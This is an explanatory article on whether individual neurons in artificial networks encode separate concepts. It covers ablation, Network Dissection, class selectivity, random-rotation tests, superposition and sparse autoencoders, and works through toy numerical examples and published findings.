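# Do individual neurons encode separate concepts? Evidence from removing neurons and from random subsets of neurons

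## What it means for a neuron to encode its own concept

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, and each number in the output list belongs to one neuron (many authors say "unit"). Because neurons are the obvious small parts of a network, people often explain a network by saying what each neuron stands for. They might say that one neuron detects wheels and another detects fur. This assumes that a neuron has a meaningful concept of its own.

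A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for a given input. Image networks are often convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights across the picture to produce a grid of activations, called a feature map, that shows where a pattern occurs. In these networks, "neuron" usually means the entire feature map. The vector of all the neurons' activations in a layer is the layer's representation of the input.

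Large networks are expensive to train, so engineers usually take a pre-trained model, one already trained on a large general dataset, and reuse its representation for a new job, called the downstream task. They usually use the output of the penultimate layer, the last one before the output classifier. In ResNet50, a standard convolutional image classifier, that layer has 2,048 neurons, so it represents each image as 2,048 numbers. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) use the standard method. They freeze the pre-trained network, run the downstream task's images through it, and train only a new linear classifier on the activations.

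A classifier of this kind is a linear probe. With *h* for the vector of activations, it computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where *W* has one row of weights per class, *b* is a constant for each class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only *W* and *b*. The probe can do no more than weigh and add, so when it succeeds, the information (or something closely correlated with it) was already in the activations in an accessible form. Whether the network itself makes any use of that information is a separate matter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks compute, point out that a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads. Failure is ambiguous too, since the probe may be too simple for the form in which the layer holds the information. As a check on the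 probe they recommend a control task, with random labels in place of the real ones. A probe that does about as well on those has shown very little.

### Grandmother cells and distributed representations

Neuroscientists debated whether single neurons encode concepts long before researchers asked the same question about artificial neural networks. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term "grandmother cell" to a joke that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969, about a surgeon who removes the brain cells that encode a patient's mother and then moves on to grandmothers. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski made a similar but serious proposal for cells he called gnostic units. Researchers still disagree about whether such cells exist. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, defends the idea and lists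 Barlow and Bowers as supporters and Plaut, McClelland and Quian Quiroga as opponents. The best-known evidence comes from epilepsy patients with electrodes in the brain. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe neurons that respond to different photographs of one person and also to the person's written and spoken name. But a neuron that fired for Jennifer Aniston also fired for her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, though not for the rest of the cast. Barwich takes such results as evidence for sparse coding, in which each stimulus activates a small group of neurons and each neuron can belong to several groups. Barwich also thinks the grandmother cell idea ran into trouble partly because nobody had agreed on what the term meant, including whether the cell was for one particular grandmother or for grandmothers in general.

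In computing, the same choice arose in designing networks. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) use the term local representation for a network with one computing element for each entity. They say this scheme is the most straightforward and the easiest to understand because the network's structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge, and they suspect that many people think it is the best scheme for that reason. The alternative is a distributed representation, which course slides from the University of Toronto define as a many-to-many relationship in which many neurons represent each concept and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Smolensky's *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* suggests that the numerical variables in such a network correspond to fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. If so, a neuron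 could have a definite role even if we have no word for it.

### Four claims in one label

"This neuron encodes beds" is about as loose as "grandmother cell" was. A concept, for Barez and colleagues, is a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. "Bed" is an easy case. The difficulty is in "encodes", which can mean any of four things:

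1. Selectivity: the neuron responds to beds and not to other things.
2. Disjointness: no other neuron in the layer carries beds.
3. Necessity: the network relies on this neuron for beds, so that its behavior suffers without it.
4. Sufficiency: this neuron is enough to convey "bed" without help from the others.

Suppose a network sorts photographs by scene (bedroom, kitchen, street and so on), and one neuron in its penultimate layer has an activation of 10 when the photograph contains a bed and 0 otherwise. Researchers have measured a similar neuron in a real classifier, but an invented one makes it easier to examine each part of the claim separately. The network labels a photograph "bedroom" when a weighted sum of the layer's activations exceeds 8. If the bed neuron has weight 1 and nothing else contributes to the sum, all four parts of the claim hold. Small changes to this setup make the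 parts fail one at a time.

Suppose the neuron also reaches 4 for billiard tables, which are large, flat and rectangular like beds. It now responds to two concepts, which makes it polysemantic, and the label "bed" describes at most half of what it responds to. Nothing else changes. A billiard table brings the sum only to 4, so the network still doesn't classify a pub as a bedroom. A bed still brings the sum to 10, and without this neuron the network would still never answer "bedroom".

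Disjointness fails if we restore the original neuron and add an exact copy to which the output classifier gives a weight of zero. Both neurons then carry information about beds, but the network relies only on the original. Barez and colleagues have this situation in mind when they speak of information that later computation never accesses. If the copy also has a weight of 1, the sum for a bedroom is 20, and removing either neuron leaves 10, which is still above the threshold. Neither neuron is then necessary by itself. Overlap between neurons often undermines necessity in this way, which is one reason people conflate disjointness with necessity.

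A neuron can also be unnecessary even if no other neuron encodes its concept. Suppose the layer has a pillow neuron and a bedside-lamp neuron, each of which adds 5 to the "bedroom" score when its object is in the picture. A typical bedroom with a bed, pillows and a lamp scores 20. Removing the bed neuron lowers the score to 10, and the answer is still "bedroom". For a bare room with only a bed in it, the same removal lowers the score from 10 to 0. So whether the bed neuron is necessary depends on which photographs one tests.

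In a final example, the threshold is 13, and a neuron that adds 5 for any indoor scene replaces the pillow and lamp neurons. A bed indoors gives 15 and counts as a bedroom. The bed neuron is selective, the only one of its kind, and necessary, because without it the total is only 5. But by itself it gives 10, which is too little to produce the answer "bedroom".

### What each experiment can test

Researchers test the first part, selectivity, by running many labeled images through the network and checking whether the neuron's activations match one of the labels. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, treat this as the counterpart of receptive field analysis in neuroscience, the search for the stimulus that makes a neuron respond most. In an artificial network, researchers can also synthesize an image that activates a neuron as strongly as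 possible, although the image does not always have a sensible description, especially in the middle layers.

Whether a neuron appears to encode a single concept depends on which concepts were tested. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports 314 human neurons that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Only 86 of them also responded to the written name, so the other 228 were shown to be selective for a picture but not for a concept. The paper also notes that any of the neurons that responded to nothing might have counted as selective if the right concept had been in the set. The opposite error is equally possible. A neuron that responds to both beds and billiard tables will look selective for beds if the set has no billiard tables.

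Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, found the same dependence when they looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a general-purpose model for data in tables. They used emergency department records, with diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each neuron and code, they measured how exceptional the association was compared with other neurons, then calculated what share of the neuron's total went to that code. A perfect grandmother cell would have a share of 1. Most neurons were not selective for any code on the list, and the highest share was 0.73. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no neuron that responds almost exclusively to a single concept. They also warn that a shorter list of codes tends to raise the share, so 0.73 would mean something different with another list.

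Necessity calls for an intervention, and the standard one is ablation. The experimenter fixes a neuron's activation at a constant, usually zero or the neuron's average, and lets the rest of the network compute as before. Barrett and colleagues keep this apart from receptive field analysis because it answers another question: how much the neuron matters to the computation, whatever it responds to. Barez and colleagues express the result as a score,

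$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the neuron ablated}}{\text{performance of the intact network}}$$

so that if the network recognizes 80% of bedrooms before the ablation and 60% after it, the bed neuron scores 0.25. They advise comparing the damage with that from ablating randomly chosen parts of the same size, since any removal may do some harm.

An experimenter who measures only overall accuracy could easily miss a neuron on which an entire class depends. If bedrooms are one of 300 equally common scene types, a network that goes from recognizing 80% of bedrooms to recognizing none loses only about 0.27 percentage points of overall accuracy.

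A null result is also harder to interpret than a positive one. If ablating a neuron changes nothing, the network may not use that neuron, or it may have a second route to the same answer, like the weighted copy or the pillows and the lamp. Barez and colleagues make this point about a related method, deleting a probe's direction from the activations. They write that unchanged behavior does not show that the network does not use the information, because redundant representations or other pathways may preserve the behavior.

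They give two tests for sufficiency. In the first, the experimenter replaces every activation except the neuron's with a reference value and measures how much of the original performance remains. In the second, the experimenter runs the network on an input without the concept, such as a photograph of a kitchen, inserts the bed neuron's activation from a photograph of a bedroom, and checks whether the answer moves towards "bedroom". The two tests can disagree because the oven and the sink in the kitchen photograph still push the answer towards "kitchen". In a weaker sense, a neuron is sufficient if a probe that receives only its activation can detect the concept. Such a probe may pick out beds very well even when the bed neuron could not bring about the answer by itself, as in the example with the threshold of 13. It is hard for one neuron to pass the tests for both necessity and sufficiency.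 According to Barez and colleagues, even a circuit, a set of connected components that researchers pick out because it seems to produce some behavior, is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

The remaining condition, disjointness, is hard to test directly because it concerns every other neuron in the layer. One could repeat the matching for all of them and count how many match beds, at least for concepts that somebody has labeled. Transfer from random subsets offers an indirect test. Nanda and colleagues train a new linear probe on a random subset of the neurons in the penultimate layer and compare its accuracy on a downstream task with that of a probe on the full layer. A random fifth of the layer has only a one in five chance of including any given neuron. If every concept were encoded in a single neuron, such a subset would lose most concepts, and accuracy should drop on a task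 that needed them. Often it drops little, a pattern that Nanda and colleagues call diffused redundancy.

High probe accuracy on a random subset of neurons is not enough to show that neurons share concepts. The new probe learns its own weights, so it can use the idle copy of the bed neuron that the scene classifier ignores. Its accuracy therefore measures what information is available in the subset, not what the original network relied on. The downstream task also may not require recognizing beds. CIFAR10, one of the tasks that Nanda and colleagues use, consists of ten classes of animals and vehicles. Even when beds do matter, the probe may rely on pillows and lamps instead. It could then score well on a subset that lacks the bed neuron, and we still wouldn't know whether any other neuron encodes beds.

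## Measuring how well one neuron matches one concept

The quickest way to guess what a neuron stands for is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, define these as the images that satisfy, or nearly satisfy,

$$x' = \underset{x \in I}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where *I* is a set of images that the network did not see in training, φ(*x*) is the layer's representation of image *x*, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is a vector with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. The product picks out the activation of neuron *i*. A person then looks at the top images and decides what they have in common.

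Judging a neuron by its top images can be badly misleading, because they are such a small part of what it responds to. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Adapting an earlier rule, they called a neuron an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. One neuron passed with 59 Monarch butterflies among its 60 images. But the image set contained 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 of them did not activate the neuron at all. Lowering the activation threshold includes more Monarchs, but at the threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, over 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the images showed a Monarch, so even if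 the neuron responds to only a modest share of the other images, they far outnumber the Monarchs.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the same problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a neuron is active only for the dogs and the cat, every picture that activates it fits both "pet" and "animal", so a judge who sees only those pictures has no reason to prefer "pet". To choose correctly, the judge also needs to see the pictures that did not activate the neuron.

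### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judge with a dataset and scored neurons on all of it. Their dataset, Broden, merges several image collections with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colors, 1,197 concepts in all. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that the concept occupies. For each neuron *k* in a convolutional network, the method works as follows:

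1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labeled image and mark the area above the threshold. Call this area *M<sub>k</sub>*(*x*).
4. For every concept *c*, compare the marked area with the labeled area *L<sub>c</sub>*(*x*).

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

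$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts pixels in both areas, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one. A neuron qualifies as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the neuron gets the label of the highest-scoring concept.

Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels in total and beds cover 1,500 of them. The neuron is above its threshold at 500 pixels, and 300 of those lie on beds. The union is 500 + 1,500 − 300 = 1,700 pixels, so the IoU is 300/1,700, or about 0.18, and the neuron counts as a bed detector. Even if all 500 pixels lay on beds, the score would be only 0.33, because beds cover 1,500 pixels. A low score can therefore partly reflect the size of the concept. The neuron would still pass with only 77 pixels on beds and the other 85% of its pixels elsewhere. A neuron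 whose activity was unrelated to beds would overlap them at only 7 or 8 pixels by chance, so the cut-off rules out chance matches, but it allows a label that describes a small part of what activates the neuron.

IoU avoids the problem with the pets. In the six-picture example, counting pictures instead of pixels, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks of this kind on 18 measures. They either deleted half of a correct concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or added enough random labels to double the total, which makes it too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five measures passed, including IoU and ordinary correlation. Scoring only the most activating inputs never gave a lower score to the broadened concepts.

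Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fit. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people. These percentages cover only neurons that people had already found interpretable.

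In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a later version of the method to VGG-16, another convolutional network, which they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. None of the training labels was "airplane", though some were places like "runway" and "hangar". Neuron 150 in the last convolutional layer nevertheless matched airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09. A threshold on its activation also separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else.

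The airplane neuron's 85.6% accuracy does not necessarily make it far better than the Monarch neuron. If it is right about 85.6% of the images with airplanes and 85.6% of those without, and all 1,000 classes are the same size, about 99% of the images above its threshold show no airplane. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good a neuron must be to be called a "detector", which Gale and colleagues accept is a question of terminology. But another of their findings is harder to attribute to terminology. They looked at the neuron with the highest Network Dissection score for buses in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, and none of the 60 ImageNet photographs that activated it most belonged to a bus class.

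### The class selectivity index

Researchers often have a class label for each image but no outlines of objects. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed an index from neuroscience for this situation:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the neuron's highest mean activation for any class, and μ<sub>−max</sub> is its mean activation across all the other classes. A convolutional neuron's activation is the average over its whole feature map. The index is 0 if the mean is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron is active for one class only.

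Suppose there are ten equally common classes. Neuron A has an activation of 10 for bedrooms and 0 for everything else, so its index is (10 − 0)/(10 + 0) = 1. Neuron B has an activation of 2 for five of the classes and 1 for the other five. Its highest class mean is 2, and the mean of the other nine is 13/9, or about 1.44, so its index is about (2 − 1.44)/(2 + 1.44), or 0.16.

By this measure neuron B looks nearly useless, but its activation always rules out half of the classes. Mutual information gives it credit for that. It measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class:

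$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

where *A* is the activation, *Y* is the class, and *H* is uncertainty in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). Neuron B provides exactly 1 bit. Neuron A provides only 0.47 bits, because nine times out of ten it says no more than "not a bedroom". With 1,000 classes instead of ten, a neuron like A would provide about 0.01 bits and still have an index of 1. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* makes this point too: the 2018 paper warns that a neuron which singles out one class can have low mutual information when there are many classes.

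The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with and without batch normalization, a technique that standardizes activations during training. Neurons in the networks with batch normalization had lower class selectivity and higher mutual information.

A neuron can also have a high index while responding to many classes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for each of 53 classes out of 1,000, and 0 for the rest. The mean for "the other classes" is then only about 0.52, because it includes 947 zeros, and the index is 0.90. This may help explain why, of 2,239 neurons that Gale and colleagues tested in AlexNet's last hidden layer, 1,487 had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of their top 60 images from one class. The index also doesn't directly measure whether the network needs the neuron, although Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018),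 in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that it helps predict how much removing the neuron reduces accuracy on individual classes.

### Neurons compared with random directions

Scoring neurons with any of these measures assumes that neurons are the right units to score. The same measures can be applied to any direction in the layer's activation space, that is, to any weighted sum of neurons. If random directions match concepts as well as neurons do, then a neuron that matches a concept is not special.

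Szegedy and colleagues tested this on AlexNet and on a network trained on handwritten digits by replacing *e<sub>i</sub>* in their formula with a random vector *v*. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a neuron. For example, one random direction in the digit network picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

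Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2017 by rotating an entire layer. Suppose a layer has a wheel neuron *w* and a fur neuron *f*. A rotation could replace them with (*w* + *f*)/√2 and (*w* − *f*)/√2. Each new number depends on both wheels and fur, but adding and subtracting the two, then dividing by √2, recovers *w* and *f* exactly. The rotation also preserves all distances between images and changes only how well single numbers match single concepts.

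They applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Network Dissection then found detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. Partial rotations produced drops that grew with the size of the rotation. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count fell in both. They also retrained the later layers of a scene network on the rotated activations. It reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% for the same retraining without the rotation. The rotation therefore had little effect on accuracy, even though individual coordinates matched far fewer concepts.

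The groups disagree mainly because they looked at different amounts of the data. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, and they acknowledge that this does not explain the behavior on other inputs. Zhou and colleagues found a case like the Monarch problem, but for a direction instead of a neuron. After rotation, the best direction for "head" had top image patches that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best head neuron.

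The source of the concepts probably matters too. A person can describe any pattern, such as a loop at the lower left of a digit, while Network Dissection can only find concepts labelled in Broden. Some of the rotated directions may have had consistent patterns that Broden has no label for. The method also counts only detectors that score above a cut-off, so a concept whose best score falls from 0.05 to 0.03 is no longer counted. The 80% figure is good evidence that neurons line up with familiar visual concepts better than random directions do, but it doesn't mean that the rotated coordinates match those concepts 80% less closely.

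*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gives the usual explanation for why individual neurons would line up with concepts. Nonlinear functions, such as the one that turns negative values into zero, act on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture treats differently from other directions.

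Language models show a similar but much smaller effect. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models with one another, with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and with linguistic features such as grammaticality. They matched each target, such as a neuron in another model, to the single coordinate that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on new sentences. Between models, the correlation averaged 0.27 for the original neurons and 0.25 after a full random rotation. For the two sets of brain data, it fell from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052. These drops are small, but they occurred in every model pair and every model-to-brain comparison. A rotation chosen to maximize the match did better than the original neurons in essentially every comparison.

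### Scoring strength and exclusiveness together

A neuron matches one concept well only if its association with that concept is both strong and exclusive. A neuron may track beds closely but track sofas just as closely, or it may be very faintly associated with beds and not associated with anything else. In their search of TabPFN, Knauer and Rodner scored both strength and selectivity, but their strength score only ranked neurons against one another, so the best neuron for any diagnosis got the maximum even if the association was weak. One neuron had the maximum strength score but a selectivity of only 0.30, and the result was not statistically significant. The best match was significant in two of the four medical prediction tasks they studied.

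Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, changed the strength score, which they call saliency, to mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1. Selectivity is still one concept's share of the neuron's total:

$$\text{selectivity}_{i,j} = \frac{\text{saliency}_{i,j}}{\sum_{c} \text{saliency}_{i,c}}$$

A neuron with a saliency of 0.02 for heart failure and 0 for every other diagnosis has a perfect selectivity of 1, but its activation is almost useless for identifying which patients have heart failure. Looking at both scores makes this clear. To check that the scores were better than chance, the researchers shuffled the diagnoses among the patients many times and recomputed both scores each time.

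In a newer version of TabPFN, fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for a diagnosis. One of them, in a late layer, responded to diseases of the circulatory system. Another, in the earliest layer, responded to disorders of fluid and electrolyte balance and, more weakly, to the closely related diagnosis of fluid loss. These few neurons match single concepts better than chance, but a neuron can pass the significance test and still respond to other concepts.

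### How many neurons share a label

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that any match between a neuron and a concept is a correlation, so Network Dissection cannot show whether the network needs the matched neurons.

The list of concepts also affects the result. With selectivity scores like those in *ConceptTracer*, a neuron with no preference would give each concept a share of about 4% on a list of 24 diagnoses and 0.3% on a list of 354. Network Dissection can only use labels from its list. It labelled one AlexNet neuron "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". Keeping only the best label can also hide a second concept. For example, one GoogLeNet neuron responded to both horses and dogs, so it may be polysemantic.

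Disjointness depends mainly on how many neurons get the same label. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that up to 37 neurons in a version of ResNet matched "airplane", and that most concepts that matched any neuron matched many. Yet only a small fraction of the neurons passed the 0.04 cut-off for any concept, and about three quarters of the concepts in the dataset matched no neuron. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues (2020) found that the 512 neurons matched 93 of the 1,825 concepts tested, and that several concepts, including airplanes and heads, had more than one neuron.

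Adding neurons to a layer does not necessarily increase the number of distinct concepts it detects. In their 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 neurons to 768 and found more detectors and more distinct concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048, hardly increased the number of distinct concepts. Most of the extra neurons must have repeated a label or matched nothing on the list.

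These counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that each concept has one neuron, at least for concepts as broad as "airplane", but they don't prove that neurons with the same label carry the same information. In the earlier example, a neuron had to be active on only 77 of the 1,500 bed pixels to count as a bed detector, so nineteen neurons could all qualify without any two being active on the same bed pixel. One might respond to pillows and another to headboards, and each could then be the only neuron for a narrower concept. The counts also leave out neurons that score just below 0.04, so a concept with exactly one detector may still have other neurons that carry information about it.

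## Neurons with several concepts and concepts with several neurons

The GoogLeNet neuron that responds to both horses and dogs encodes two concepts, while the 37 ResNet neurons that match "airplane" all encode the same concept. Both findings conflict with the idea that each concept has its own neuron, but a layer can have either problem without the other.

To define them exactly, say that a neuron carries a concept if its activation differs reliably between inputs with the concept and similar inputs without it. Let *r<sub>i,c</sub>* be 1 if neuron *i* carries concept *c* and 0 if it does not. Then

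$$n_i = \sum_c r_{i,c} \qquad\qquad m_c = \sum_i r_{i,c}$$

where *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of concepts in neuron *i* and *m<sub>c</sub>* is the number of neurons that carry concept *c*. A neuron is polysemantic if *n<sub>i</sub>* is more than 1 and the concepts are unrelated. (A neuron for both "dog" and "animal" doesn't qualify.) A concept is shared if *m<sub>c</sub>* is more than 1. Two neurons are enough to show that neither condition implies the other:

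| Layer | Neuron A is active for | Neuron B is active for | Polysemantic neurons? | Shared concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | beds | ovens | no | no |
| Crowded | beds, billiard tables | ovens, dogs | yes | no |
| Duplicated | beds | beds | no | yes |
| Overlapping | beds, billiard tables | beds, ovens | yes | yes |

In the duplicated layer, activity in either neuron is enough to identify a bed. In the overlapping layer, it takes both: if both neurons are active and the picture contains only one of these objects, that object must be a bed. This is a distributed representation of "bed", since the concept is represented by the combination of neurons rather than by either one alone.

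The overlapping layer also distinguishes three objects with only two neurons. But a pub kitchen with a billiard table and an oven activates both neurons, just as a bedroom does. The network will rarely confuse the two if billiard tables and ovens hardly ever appear together.

### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this trade-off in very small networks. The paper uses "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout, and assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature looks like slightly activating others, which the paper calls interference.

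The smallest interesting case is three features in two dimensions. The best one can do is to space the directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The layer stores the features' values *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> as the sum *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>*d*<sub>3</sub>. To read a feature back, take the product of *h* with its direction. Any two of these directions have a product of −1/2, so each feature subtracts half of its value from the reading of each of the others. A ReLU, the function that turns negative values into zero, then cleans up the result:

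$$\hat{x}_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3\right)$$

and likewise for the other two. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1.

- If only feature 1 is active, the products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU removes the negative numbers, and the readings are exactly right.
- If features 1 and 2 are active, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.
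- If all three are active, they cancel out. Every reading is 0, and the squared error is 3.

The alternative is to give two features an axis each and drop the third. If each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the others, the best constant guess for the missing one is *p*, and the expected errors are

$$E_{\text{superposition}} = 3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + p^3 \cdot 3 = 1.5\,p^2(1+p) \qquad\qquad E_{\text{dropping}} = p(1-p)$$

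When features are active 1% of the time, superposition has an expected error of about 0.00015, while dropping a feature has an expected error of 0.0099, about 65 times as much. When they are active half of the time, superposition is worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25. The two errors are equal when the probability *p* that a feature is active is 1/3. Sparsity helps because interference causes errors only when two features are active at once, which happens with a probability of roughly *p*², while a missing feature causes an error whenever it is active. The ReLU is essential because without it, a single active feature already produces two false readings of −1/2. At *p* = 1%, this raises the expected error to about 0.015, which is worse than dropping a feature.

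Nobody had to place the directions by hand in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues. They trained networks to compress a list of *n* features into *m* dimensions and recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Here *I<sub>i</sub>* is the importance of feature *i*, and a separate setting controls how often features are zero. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than five. It started with the less important ones, often placing two in exactly opposite directions, and used other arrangements as it stored more. In another experiment, small networks computed the absolute values of features in superposition.

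These results showed that superposition can occur in a trained network and gave researchers a reason to expect polysemantic neurons. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must represent more than one feature. In the example above, the first coordinate of *h* responds to all three features and the second to two. But Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data with known features, and wrote that it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks.

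Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. In the earlier example of a rotated layer, each coordinate responded to both wheels and fur, though the layer had only two features in two dimensions. An observer may also fail to recognize the single concept that a neuron encodes. A comment on the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Someone who hadn't studied thermodynamics might look at a few examples and see no common theme.

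### When a single coordinate is special

The axes in the three-feature example were arbitrary. Rotating all three directions together changes both coordinates of *h* but none of the products between directions, so every reading stays the same. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a non-privileged basis. Their example is word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix *M* and building *M*<sup>−1</sup> into the next weights changes the coordinates but not the model's outputs, so we have no reason to expect any single coordinate to have a meaning.

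A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector counterclockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so this basis is privileged. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, as they did in the rotation test of Bau and colleagues, but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues use "neuron" only for coordinates in a privileged basis, although many researchers use it for any coordinate of a layer.

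A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has both privileged and non-privileged bases. Its neurons in the narrow sense are in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which have a privileged basis because they apply a nonlinearity to each number separately. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that later blocks read. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so its basis is mostly non-privileged.

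The layers that people reuse for downstream tasks fall on different sides of this line:

- ResNet50's penultimate layer applies a ReLU to each feature map and then averages each map separately. Its 2,048 coordinates are privileged.
- A vision transformer processes patches of an image much as a language model processes words. Its output usually comes from the residual stream after a final normalization step. That step rescales the numbers but doesn't pass each one through a nonlinearity, so the coordinates are close to non-privileged. Normalization and some training algorithms do treat coordinates slightly differently, which could cause a weak alignment.
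- A text embedding, one vector for a whole sentence or document, also usually comes from a transformer's residual stream, often as an average over the words. People normally compare embeddings by the angle between them, which no rotation changes. This basis is close to non-privileged too.

Failing to find concepts in single coordinates is therefore more informative for a ResNet than for a text embedding, where there was little reason to expect them.

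### Replacing neurons with learned features

If superposition is common, the natural remedy is to look for the feature directions and stop labeling neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that tries to do this. It rewrites an activation vector *a* as a much longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs *a* from the list:

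$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first part of the loss penalizes bad reconstructions, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Some versions instead keep only the *k* largest features. The columns of *W<sub>d</sub>* form a dictionary of directions, which can far outnumber the neurons. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates the MLP's computation rather than only describing its activations. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

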